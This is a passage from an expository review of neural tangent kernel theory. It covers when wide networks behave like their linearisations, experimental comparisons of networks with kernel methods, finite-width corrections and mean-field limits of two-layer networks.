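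In deeper networks, a weight also affects neurons in later layers, so the Hessian is no longer diagonal. Liu and colleagues proved that with high probability its norm still falls like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, within any fixed distance R of the starting weights, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The tangent kernel can then change by at most about order R/√m in this region. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (in which layers add their outputs to their inputs) with smooth activations and a linear output layer.

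### The dispute over small movement

Chizat and colleagues attributed lazy training to a choice of scale, which is often implicit. Others have said that the kernel stays constant because the weights of a wide network barely move. Liu and colleagues reject both explanations for the networks that Jacot and colleagues studied.

In the network above, training changes each of the m weights by order 1/√m, so the total Euclidean distance moved is of order 1 and does not shrink with the width. It cannot shrink, because if the gradient's norm is at most G, changing the output by 1 requires moving the weights a distance of at least 1/G. The error of the linear approximation is about ½δᵀ(∇²f)δ, where δ is the vector of all the weight changes. Because δ has length of order 1, a small Hessian is enough to make this error small, but small changes in the individual weights are not.

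Their objection to the rescaling argument is that multiplying the model by c is equivalent to dividing the labels by c. If the initial output is zero, this rescaling reduces the error term in ρ and leaves ‖F″‖/‖J‖² unchanged. In a standard wide network, the initial output and the labels are both of order 1, so the error term is not small, but ‖F″‖/‖J‖² is.

This objection applies to rescaling as an explanation, but not to the criterion, which contains both factors. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, Chizat and colleagues had already used the second derivative to bound ρ for two-layer networks. For a network of width m with a factor a in front of the sum over neurons, the bound is of order 1/√m + 1/(ma). As m grows, the bound vanishes for a = 1/√m but not for a = 1/m, which leads to a different infinite-width limit. Width alone therefore does not guarantee linearity, which supports Chizat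 and colleagues' emphasis on scale.

The distance the weights move also depends on how we scale them. Liu and colleagues note that practitioners often put the factor 1/√m in the initial weights instead of in the formula for the network. The total movement then shrinks like 1/√m, but the derivatives grow to compensate, so ρ is unchanged. The two groups can therefore use the same criterion to predict linear behaviour, even though they disagree about its cause.

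### Nonlinear outputs and narrow layers

Applying a nonlinear function φ to the output of a wide network is enough to make the tangent kernel change during training. On the diagonal, the new kernel is φ′(f)²K(x, x), and φ′(f) changes as φ(f) moves towards the label. For example, if φ is the sigmoid, training starts at f = 0, and the label is 0.9, then φ′ falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the kernel falls to about 13% of its initial value however wide the network is.

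Liu and colleagues measured the relative change in the kernel on 60 synthetic data points, using networks of 30 to 1,000,000 hidden neurons. The change shrank as the width grew when the output was linear, but it remained large at every width when the output was softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) or swish (a smooth function similar to ReLU).

Training can still succeed when the kernel changes. Liu and colleagues proved that if the slope of φ stays bounded away from zero, gradient descent with small enough steps on a wide enough network converges exponentially fast to zero loss. If φ is strictly increasing, the RKHS formula can also still apply, but to f with the transformed labels φ⁻¹(y). The weights still move along the weight-gradients of f, which stay almost fixed in a wide network. By the same argument as for a single neuron with a strictly monotonic activation, a zero-loss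 limit is therefore close to the nearest weights that give f = φ⁻¹(y).

A narrow hidden layer between wide ones also prevents linearity. If the narrow layer has one neuron, f is a nonlinear function of that neuron's output, and training changes that output by an amount that does not vanish as the other layers widen. For such a network with quadratic activations, Liu and colleagues proved that the Hessian norm stays above a positive constant with high probability. In their experiments, the other hidden layers had 10,000 neurons. As the narrow layer widened from 3 to 1,000 neurons, the relative kernel change fell roughly as one over the square root of its width.

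### Depth comparable to width

The infinite-width theorem fixes the depth before the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied random fully connected ReLU networks in which both are large. For depth ℓ and width m, they proved that

E[K(x, x)²] / E[K(x, x)]² grows like exp(5ℓ/m),

up to constant factors. The exponential is about 1.05 for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons, but about 148 when depth equals width. The kernel is then highly random at the start, even if both numbers are enormous.

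The kernel also changes during training. For a single step on one input x with d coordinates, Hanin and Nica found that the average relative change in K(x, x), per unit of step size, scales like ℓ²/(md) times the same exponential. They suggest that such networks could learn features from the data. But they cite earlier results that training becomes numerically unstable unless ℓ/m is fairly small, so they expect useful behaviour only when this ratio is small but not zero.

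Whether the linear approximation holds also depends on the size of the initial weights, which determines whether a deep network starts in the "ordered" or "chaotic" phase. In the ordered phase, a deep random network makes the representations of different inputs almost identical, while in the chaotic phase they stay distinct. The boundary between the phases is called the edge of chaos. *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Seleznova, 2024) found that the kernel's randomness grows exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase and at the edge of chaos, but not in the ordered phase. A deep network's kernel can stay constant during training only in the ordered phase.

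A kernel that stays constant during training may still be of little use in a very deep network. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, took the width to infinity first and then increased the depth. In the ordered and chaotic phases, the NTK between different inputs approaches the same value exponentially fast as depth grows, so it no longer distinguishes one pair from another. At the edge of chaos, it loses this information more slowly.

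The ReLU recursion in the previous section is at the edge of chaos. As the depth grows, K(x, x′) for two different inputs of length 1 tends to a quarter of K(x, x). Every new input then has the same kernel value with every training input, so if f₀ = 0, the linearised network makes the same prediction for all new inputs. In Hayou and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, linearised training of a 300-layer network reached an accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent from the edge of chaos learned the task. With 30 layers, both methods learned it.

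### Large steps

As in linear regression, gradient descent on the linearised model diverges if the step size η exceeds 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the start of training. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed that a real network can converge with larger steps, because its kernel changes during training.

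They studied a wide version of the model uv, f = (1/√m) Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ, with label 0. Its tangent kernel is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, and each step gives exactly

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f and λ → λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

If the learning rate η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial value of the tangent kernel's largest eigenvalue λ, the network output f grows at first while λ hardly changes. Once f is of order √m, where m is the network's width, λ falls quickly. When λ is below 2/η, training can converge. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

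For example, let m = 10,000, f = 1, λ = 2 and η = 1.5. In the linearised model, |f| doubles at every step. In the actual model, |f| reaches about 57 after seven steps and then falls to zero, and λ ends at about 0.15. The criterion gives ρ = 0.005 at the start, but its derivation assumes small steps.

For deep ReLU networks, Lewkowycz and colleagues found experimentally that training can converge for step sizes up to about 12/λ₀. The catapult takes a number of steps proportional to log m, so an infinite-width limit with a fixed number of steps does not capture it. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) adds that the transition at 2/λ₀ becomes sharper as the width grows.

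### Long training with the logistic loss

With the squared loss, the residuals can shrink fast enough that the weights converge near their initial values. With the logistic loss, the weights must eventually move far from those values, as they do in linear classification. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025) proved in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* that, for fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width, the empirical tangent kernel at some time differs from the infinite-width NTK by at least λ/(2n²) for some pair of inputs. Here n is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix.

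The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to the NTK at all times, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive. Training would then drive the output on every example to plus or minus infinity. Some weights would have to grow without bound to produce such outputs, and so would the kernel, which contradicts the assumption.

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the kernel itself appeared to go to infinity, but they did not prove that it does, despite the paper's title. In one experiment, they trained a network of width 500 for 100,000 passes over a set of handwritten digits.

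This result is consistent with the fixed-time bounds, which guarantee that a sufficiently wide network stays close to its linearisation up to any time chosen in advance. The linear approximation can fail extremely late. In the model uv with s = 10 and label +1, the kernel is K = √(10,000 + 4f²) for the logistic loss as well. The output f passes 1 at about t = 0.03, but the kernel grows by 41% only when f reaches 50, at about t = 4 × 10¹⁹. The theorem therefore matters mainly for claims about the limit of training, such as convergence to a maximum-margin solution.

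### How much width the proofs require

The condition ρ < (σ/‖J‖)³/16 roughly explains why convergence proofs need so many neurons. For the one-hidden-layer network above with n examples, the initial error and ‖J‖ are each at most of order √n, and ‖F″‖ is at most of order √(n/m). The condition then holds once m is of order n³/σ⁶. These are worst-case estimates, so the true requirement may be much smaller.

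Published requirements on network size vary widely because the proofs assume different losses and architectures and use different methods. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) lists several. For n training examples, Cao and Gu require a width of order n⁷, which is on the order of 10²¹ neurons for 1,000 examples. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require more than n² weights, or more than a million for the same dataset. For two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky require a width that grows only as a power of a logarithm.

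These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but smaller networks may also converge. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) extends exponential convergence in the lazy regime to a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent. Other recent work does not rely on the linear approximation. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves convergence for one-hidden-layer networks when the inputs are weakly correlated. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one block near the output to be wide, but guarantees only that training gets close to a stationary point, which may not be a global minimum. Convergence guarantees proved without linearisation do not also provide the RKHS formula for the solution.

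### Corrections at finite width

At finite width, the tangent kernel K varies across random initializations and drifts during training. Finite-width corrections estimate both effects as a series in 1/m. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) describes the drift with an infinite chain of equations, in which the rate of change of the output depends on K, the rate of change of K depends on a third-order kernel, and so on. Each new kernel is the inner product of the previous kernel's weight gradient with ∇f.

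In the wide version of uv trained by gradient flow, with residual r = y − f, the chain begins

df/dt = Kr, dK/dt = (4f/m) r, d(4f/m)/dt = (4K/m) r.

The next kernel is 16f/m², so to first order in 1/m we can ignore it and treat 4K/m as constant. This leaves a finite set of equations. If K starts at 2 and f rises from 0 to 1, K increases by about 1/m, or 0.01 at width 100. This is much less than the upper bound of order 1/√m from the Hessian argument.

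For general networks, the corrections involve many more terms. Guillen, Misof and Gerken organised these terms using Feynman diagrams, which physicists use for similar series, in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025). Their first-order results matched the statistics of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU networks, they found no correction to the diagonal values K(x, x). This agrees with Hanin and Nica's formula for the mean of K(x, x), which does not depend on the hidden widths, although the variance does.

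Such a series is useful only while its later terms are small. Hanin and Nica's results suggest that in deep networks the expansion should be in ℓ/m instead of 1/m, so the series doesn't apply to a network as deep as it is wide. Large steps cause a similar problem, because during a catapult f reaches order √m and the first-order change in the kernel is as large as the kernel itself.

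## Do networks of practical size behave like their linearisations?

In experiments published between 2019 and 2023, most networks of practical size did not behave like their linearisations. The tangent kernels of ordinary image classifiers changed a lot during training, and trained convolutional networks usually predicted better than the kernel methods that should match them at infinite width. But kernel methods did as well as or better than the networks when the networks were fully connected or the datasets were small. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model can also be close to linear.

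Researchers compare a trained network with two kernel methods, its own linearisation and the NTK.

### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. In 2019, Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on these images. They subtracted the network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the difference by a constant c, which they increased from 1 (ordinary training) to 10⁷ to move the network gradually into the linearised regime. As c grew, accuracy on new images fell substantially and then levelled off.

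They then tested whether widening two networks would improve the linearised versions. VGG-11 got 8 times as many channels (the convolutional equivalent of neurons in a layer), and ResNet-18, a residual network, got 7 times as many. With c = 10⁷, VGG-11 classified 61.7% of the test images correctly and ResNet-18 56.7%, compared with 89.7% and 91.0% after ordinary training. Two other methods that learn no features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%, so fixed features alone do not explain the low scores.

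Incomplete training explains part of the gap. The linearised networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, although they had more than enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning: the kernel's eigenvalues differ so much that training fits some patterns extremely slowly. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) had the same difficulty in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* when they trained a linearised network with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions before the output layer. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%. These experiments show that linearised training can work badly in practice, but they do not test the RKHS formula, which describes the solution at zero loss.

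A smaller experiment by Chizat and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 15 points in the plane, labelled by a three-neuron network. Training loss fell almost to zero from both small and large initial weights. From small weights, the neurons turned towards the three directions that generated the labels, whereas from large weights they hardly moved. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 examples, the test loss rose with the initialisation scale until it matched that of the linearised network.

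### The exact NTK

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found an efficient way to calculate the NTK of convolutional networks exactly. They could then use the formula for the trained function without running gradient descent. For two 32 × 32-pixel images, their recursion tracks every pair of positions, about a million pairs.

They compared the kernels with networks of 1,024 channels, trained with the squared loss and without data augmentation or explicit regularisation. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

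| Layers | Network, no pooling | NTK, no pooling | Network, pooling | NTK, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The result depends on the architecture. Without pooling, the NTK is better up to 6 layers, but the network gains more from depth and is 11 points better at 21 layers. With pooling, the network is 5 to 7 points better at every depth except 3 layers. The NTK's advantage at 3 layers without pooling is less informative because that network never fitted all its training data.

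Arora and colleagues also found that a kernel built from the gradients of a finite random network can predict much worse than the exact NTK. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was up to 5 points lower. A linearised network can therefore do badly because its random kernel approximates the NTK poorly, and not only because its features stay fixed.

Lee and colleagues ran a broader comparison on CIFAR-10. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. With small learning rates and no explicit regularisation, the NTK did better than the fully connected networks and the convolutional networks without pooling, but worse than the convolutional networks with pooling.

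The kernel outperformed fully connected networks mainly because of the networks' random initial functions. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks with different starting weights, which removes much of this randomness, and the average did about as well as the kernel. Averaging also increased the lead of the pooled networks.

Several common training practices break the correspondence with the NTK, and most of them improved the networks' performance. A larger learning rate improved fully connected and pooled networks by 1 to 2 points. Penalising large weights improved every architecture by a similar amount. Combined with early stopping, the penalty gave unpooled convolutional networks a further 10 to 15 points, enough to outperform the kernels. Results for fully tuned networks therefore reflect explicit regularisation as well as implicit bias.

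Preprocessing that reduces the correlations between pixels helped the kernels too, raising the NTK with pooling to 83.2%, within 1 to 2 points of the finite network. Lee and colleagues also tested the kernel that describes an infinitely wide network when only its output layer is trained. This kernel usually did better than the NTK and reached 83.5% in the same setting, so training the hidden layers added little or nothing when their features stayed fixed.

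The infinite-width limit loses some of an unpooled convolutional network's robustness to image shifts. At infinite width, sharing weights between positions has no effect on such a network's predictions. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, the accuracy of a wide unpooled network fell as fast as that of a fully connected one. A narrow unpooled network trained with a weight penalty lost accuracy much more slowly.

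### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the tangent kernel throughout training. For kernel matrices K and K′ at two different times, they defined the kernel distance as

S = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

where ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖² = ⟨K, K⟩. Multiplying a kernel by a positive constant leaves S unchanged, so S measures changes in the kernel's shape but not in its size. Kernel velocity is the distance between two nearby times divided by the time between them.

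A small distance between kernels can still matter. The matrices [[2, 1], [1, 2]], from the earlier two-input example, and [[3, 0], [0, 3]] are only about 0.11 apart. But with the second, training fits the labels (1, −1) three times as fast, and the labels' squared RKHS norm is 2/3 instead of 2.

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly at a roughly constant rate. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so reductions in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

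To see when training settles into one region of weight space, they copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on different random batches. They then measured the error along the straight line between the copies' final weights. Copies made very early ended in separate regions, with a barrier of high error between them. For copies made after two or three epochs, the barrier had almost disappeared. The kernel velocity fell over the same period.

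They also trained the full network for some time, then linearised it at its current weights and trained the linearised model from there. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of full training. A kernel method can therefore match the network, but only with a kernel that training has already adapted to the data.

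The linear approximation fails mainly early in training, even with very small steps. Fort and colleagues found that switching to full training at a very low learning rate did better than switching to linearised training only if they switched during the first few epochs. A local analysis that starts later may describe the rest of slow training well, but it must take as given the kernel that earlier training produced.

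Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute that a network learns its kernel in a fast phase followed by a slow one. They took kernels from a convolutional network at different times during training and fitted each to the full training set. For about the first half epoch, the network behaved like its initial kernel, and the kernel's performance hardly changed. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a nearly straight line on a log-log plot of error against time.

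Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of measurements are compatible. If the error falls as a power of time, it falls by the same factor between epochs 1 and 2 as between epochs 16 and 32, so most of the improvement appears to come early on a linear time axis. Their objection is about how quickly the kernel's performance improves, and does not affect the finding that early training determines which region the network ends in.

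### Learning from more data

Vyas and colleagues measured how quickly test error falls with the number of training examples n, because the method that is more accurate on a small dataset may be less accurate on a larger one. They fitted the error to a constant times n^(−β), where a larger β means that the error falls faster as data are added.

Their main task was to distinguish dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. They used a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer. To keep the comparison fair, they used the scaling under which the network converges to its NTK, and trained the network and both kernels with the same optimiser.

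| Method | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Kernel of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

If the network and the NTK had the same error at some dataset size, these exponents would make the NTK's error about 54% higher than the network's with 100 times as much data. The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the learning rate by moderate factors, used the full gradient at every step, removed momentum or trained without early stopping. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels also had better exponents (0.276 and 0.279) than the NTK.

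With 4,000 training examples, Vyas and colleagues saw the network begin to converge to the NTK as the width grew. The finite network's initial kernel improved steadily with width, while the trained network first improved and then got worse, moving towards the NTK's higher error. The decline was clearer in a second task, which used 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels to classify digits in photographs as odd or even. For these networks, extra width eventually harmed performance by suppressing feature learning. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, accuracy usually rose with width, although convolutional networks without pooling did best at an intermediate width under the NTK scaling.

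When Vyas and colleagues trained a network and then fitted its end-of-training kernel to the same examples, the kernel's accuracy was close to the network's. But no single trained kernel matched the network across dataset sizes. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples had scaling exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097, and the final kernel kept improving as the training set grew to about a million examples.

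The higher-order kernels in the finite-width expansion also changed significantly, so a correction that lets the tangent kernel change but keeps the next kernels fixed is not enough for these networks either. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the same gap appears for every dataset and architecture.

### Optimisation, uncertainty and forgetting

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three predictions that NTK theory makes about things other than accuracy.

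One prediction is that natural gradient descent converges quickly on wide networks. The proof requires the matrix J of output gradients to stay almost constant. Within a certain distance of the starting weights, J must change by at most √λ/6, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. Wenger and colleagues tested random points at that distance. A two-layer ReLU network trained on only 16 examples violated the condition even with 10 million neurons. For this network, the theoretical bound on the change in J falls as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving the bound requires a network 64 times as wide. A 10-layer residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images violated the condition by many orders of magnitude, and adding data made the violation worse.

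This shows that the convergence guarantee does not apply to these networks. The method may still converge quickly, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and the random points need not lie near the training path.

The uncertainty test used contextual bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees the reward for that action only. An algorithm called NeuralUCB uses NTK theory to balance trying uncertain actions against choosing those that already look good. Wenger and colleagues found that, with the theoretical setting, NeuralUCB explored far too much and often did no better than random choice. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no visible difference, and a small constant amount of exploration worked best. Worst-case bounds are often too cautious, so this failure may partly reflect loose constants in the theory as well as changes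 in the kernel.

The third test concerned forgetting, the loss of accuracy on earlier tasks when a network trains on new ones. If wide networks barely change their weights, they should forget less. For two-layer networks learning rotated handwritten digits, forgetting decreased with width, and the relative change in the weights approached zero. For 10-layer residual networks on harder image tasks, forgetting decreased with width only when Wenger and colleagues stopped training early, mainly because those networks had learned less to begin with. When they trained the networks fully on each task, greater width did not reduce forgetting, and the weights still moved substantially.

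### Why a fixed kernel can need more data

The NTK does not depend on the training data, so it cannot give more weight to the input directions that matter for the task. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, makes the same point about infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which cannot learn representations because their kernel is fixed.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Regularization Matters* that a network's linearisation can need many more examples than the network itself. In their example, each input has d coordinates. One of the first two is +1 or −1 and the other is 0, while the remaining coordinates are random signs. The label is +1 if the first coordinate is non-zero and −1 if the second is, so y = x₁² − x₂². A two-layer ReLU network with a small penalty on its squared weights can learn this rule with on the order of d examples, but the NTK needs on the order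 of d².

The network can represent the rule with four neurons:

|x₁| − |x₂| = σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁) − σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂).

This function classifies every example with a margin of 1, and the size of its weights does not depend on d. With the logistic loss, a weak penalty leads to a solution whose margin is nearly as large as possible relative to its weight norm. Standard bounds for such a solution are proportional to the length of the inputs divided by √n. The inputs have length √(d − 1), so these bounds become small once n is much larger than d.

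All the inputs have the same length, so the NTK depends only on the inner product x·x′. Replacing x by −x leaves the label unchanged, so a linear function of x cannot predict it. The simplest useful term in the kernel is the quadratic one, (x·x′)², which gives the same weight to every product of two coordinates. There are about d²/2 such products, but only x₁² and x₂² carry information about the label.

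A simple predictor built from this term shows the difficulty:

g(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)².

On average, g(x) equals ½(x₁² − x₂²), which is half the correct label. But each (xᵢ·x)² is the square of a sum of about d random signs, so its typical size is d. Averaging n such terms with random labels leaves noise of about 1.7d/√n. The signal of ½ exceeds this noise only if n is above about 12d². NTK training produces different coefficients from the yᵢ/n used here, but the lower bound from Wei and colleagues covers those too.

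The network in this theorem globally minimises a loss with an explicit penalty. Without the penalty, gradient flow on a homogeneous network is only known to approach a KKT point of the margin problem, which may not have the largest margin. The theorem therefore shows that feature learning can reduce the amount of data needed, but not that implicit bias alone does so.

### Small datasets and fine-tuning

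A fixed kernel can be an advantage when there are few examples to learn features from. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) found that with 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 training images, a convolutional NTK was 1 to 3 points more accurate than ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network. NTK methods also did better than the corresponding finite networks on a standard collection of small, mostly non-image datasets.

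Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, which makes linear behaviour more likely. If the pretrained model makes fairly good predictions, the error in the laziness criterion starts small. The model's tangent kernel has also adapted to a large amount of data, like the kernels from later in training that Fort and colleagues tested.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 language tasks with few training examples. They phrased the tasks as predicting a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model fills the gap in "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". With such prompts, fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method based on the pretrained model's gradients. They also extended the theory to the optimiser Adam,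 using a kernel that replaces one of the two gradients with its signs.

When fine-tuning by gradient descent is close to linear, the earlier formula applies with the pretrained weights as θ₀. It doesn't explain how pretraining, where most of the feature learning happens, produced the kernel.

These measurements all predate 2025, and most used image classifiers far simpler than current AI systems. They do not settle whether today's large language models stay close to their linearisations during reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on large datasets.

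## What do infinite-width limits that keep feature learning establish?

Whether an infinitely wide network becomes linear depends on how its output and learning rate scale with width. Under one scaling, the network stays nonlinear and its weights move substantially during training, however many neurons it has. For two-layer networks, theorems about this limit show that training can reach a global minimum. With the logistic loss, they also identify the norm that the solution minimises. Both results assume that training converges.

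### Two ways to widen a network

Take the two-layer network f(x) = a Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with m = 10,000 neurons and starting weights of order 1. If a = 1/√m = 0.01, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is about 0.01. With a learning rate of order 1, training moves each weight by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.0001. These changes add up to about 1 over the 10,000 neurons.

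If a = 1/m = 0.0001, each derivative is 100 times smaller, so the output would hardly change at the same learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by m restores the speed of training. Each weight then moves by about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is as large as the weight itself.

The model f = a Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ allows an exact comparison. Suppose the weights start with variance 1 and the output starts at 0. Gradient flow gives uⱼ(t) = uⱼ(0) cosh S + vⱼ(0) sinh S, where S depends only on the residuals up to time t. The table shows the model's state when the output reaches 1.

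| | a = 1/√m | a = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Typical change in a weight | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| Tangent kernel times learning rate, start to end | 2 to 2.0001 | 2 to 2.83 |

The kernel grows by 41% at every large width when a = 1/m, but its growth vanishes as m increases when a = 1/√m. For two-layer ReLU networks with the factor 1/√m, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a wide enough network stays close to the NTK predictor at every input and at all times, with high probability. Chizat and colleagues describe 1/m as the critical scaling because any factor that shrinks more slowly leads to lazy training.

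### A distribution over neurons

With the factor 1/m, the output is an average over neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ φ(wⱼ, x),

where wⱼ now contains all the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron j, and φ(wⱼ, x) is that neuron's contribution. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so we can describe the network by the distribution μ of its neurons in weight space. The output is then f(x) = ∫ φ(w, x) dμ(w), which also makes sense for infinitely many neurons.

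For the squared loss, gradient flow with the learning rate multiplied by m gives

dwⱼ/dt = ∇g(wⱼ), where g(w) = Σᵢ rᵢ φ(w, xᵢ).

The other neurons affect neuron j only through the residuals rᵢ, which depend on μ. Neurons with the same weights therefore move together, and training carries the whole distribution along according to

∂μ/∂t = −div(μ∇g).

This is the mean-field limit, named after physical models in which each particle responds to the average effect of all the others. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that the neurons of a finite network follow this equation as m goes to infinity, if their starting distribution converges.

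In this description, a loss that is convex in the network's outputs is also convex in μ, because mixing two distributions in equal parts averages their outputs. But training can only move neurons from where they are, and it can stop at a distribution that does not minimize the loss. For example, if all the neurons start with the same weights, they stay identical, and even an infinitely wide network can compute only a multiple of what a single neuron computes.

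### When training reaches a global minimum

Chizat and Bach gave conditions that rule out such failures. The loss must be smooth and convex in the outputs. Each neuron's contribution must be homogeneous, as it is for ReLU, where multiplying all of a neuron's weights by c > 0 multiplies its contribution by c². For bounded activations such as the sigmoid, the contribution need only be proportional to the output weight. The initial distribution must also be spread out, which for ReLU means that the neurons surround the origin in weight space. Under these conditions and a technical regularity condition, if the distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum of the loss. The limits in width and time can be taken in either order.

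The function g helps to explain the proof. By homogeneity, w·∇g(w) = 2g(w), so the squared length of a neuron's weight vector changes at the rate

d‖w‖²/dt = 4g(w).

If g is positive in some direction, adding a small neuron in that direction would lower the loss. Any neuron already pointing that way grows, so training cannot have converged. The spread-out initialization ensures that such a neuron exists, because a continuous flow cannot open a gap in a set of neurons that surrounds the origin. A finite network has gaps between its neurons from the start, so the argument does not apply to it.

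Chizat and Bach's theorem requires a continuous gradient, but ReLU's gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off. They therefore replaced each incoming weight θ with θ|θ| and fixed the outgoing weights at +1 or −1. The resulting networks can represent the same functions, but training follows a different path. They could not prove that the distribution always converges, although they don't expect it to fail.

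In one experiment, ordinary ReLU networks were trained on labels from a network with four neurons. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several synthetic problems, slightly more neurons than the minimum were enough. By contrast, when the neurons' directions were fixed on a grid and only the output weights were trained, the number of neurons needed grew exponentially with the dimension.

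The theorem gives no rate of convergence and no sufficient width. It also does not determine the implicit bias, because with the squared loss and a finite training set, many distributions fit the data exactly and all of them are global minima. The theorem also covers losses with an explicit penalty on the weights, for which the limit minimises the sum of loss and penalty.

### The variation norm

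With the logistic loss, a mean-field result identifies the solution using a norm on functions. We can write a ReLU network as f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ σ(aⱼ·x + bⱼ), where each vector (aⱼ, bⱼ) has length 1. The variation norm of f is the smallest value of Σⱼ |cⱼ| over all ways of writing f in this form, including limits with infinitely many neurons.

The variation norm of f is half the smallest sum of squared weights among networks that compute f. A neuron with incoming weights w (including the bias) and outgoing weight v contributes |v|‖w‖ to the norm's sum. This contribution is at most ½(v² + ‖w‖²), with equality when the two layers are balanced (|v| = ‖w‖).

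Like the ℓ1 norm, the variation norm favours sparse solutions, which here means solutions whose neurons point in few directions. The RKHS norm for training only the output layer corresponds to an ℓ2 norm. It measures the root mean square of the output weights of neurons spread over all directions. A single neuron of unit size has variation norm 1 but infinite RKHS norm, because concentrating the output weights on one direction makes their mean square infinite.

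*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese et al., 2019) relates a version of this norm, for functions of one variable, to ∫ |f″(x)| dx, the total change in slope. This version excludes the biases, so we can set each input weight to +1 or −1. Each neuron then changes the slope by |cⱼ| at its breakpoint, so Σⱼ |cⱼ| is at least the total change in slope. The norm also penalises straight lines, as it did in the linearised regime, although their slope never changes.

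For example, consider functions through the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| | f(x) = \|x\| | Natural cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| Total change in slope, ∫ \|f″\| | 2 | 3 |
| Squared curvature, ∫ (f″)² | infinite | 6 |
| Value at x = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The first penalty favours |x|, which needs only two neurons. The second penalty favours the smooth curve. It describes the linearised regime when the breakpoints are evenly spread.

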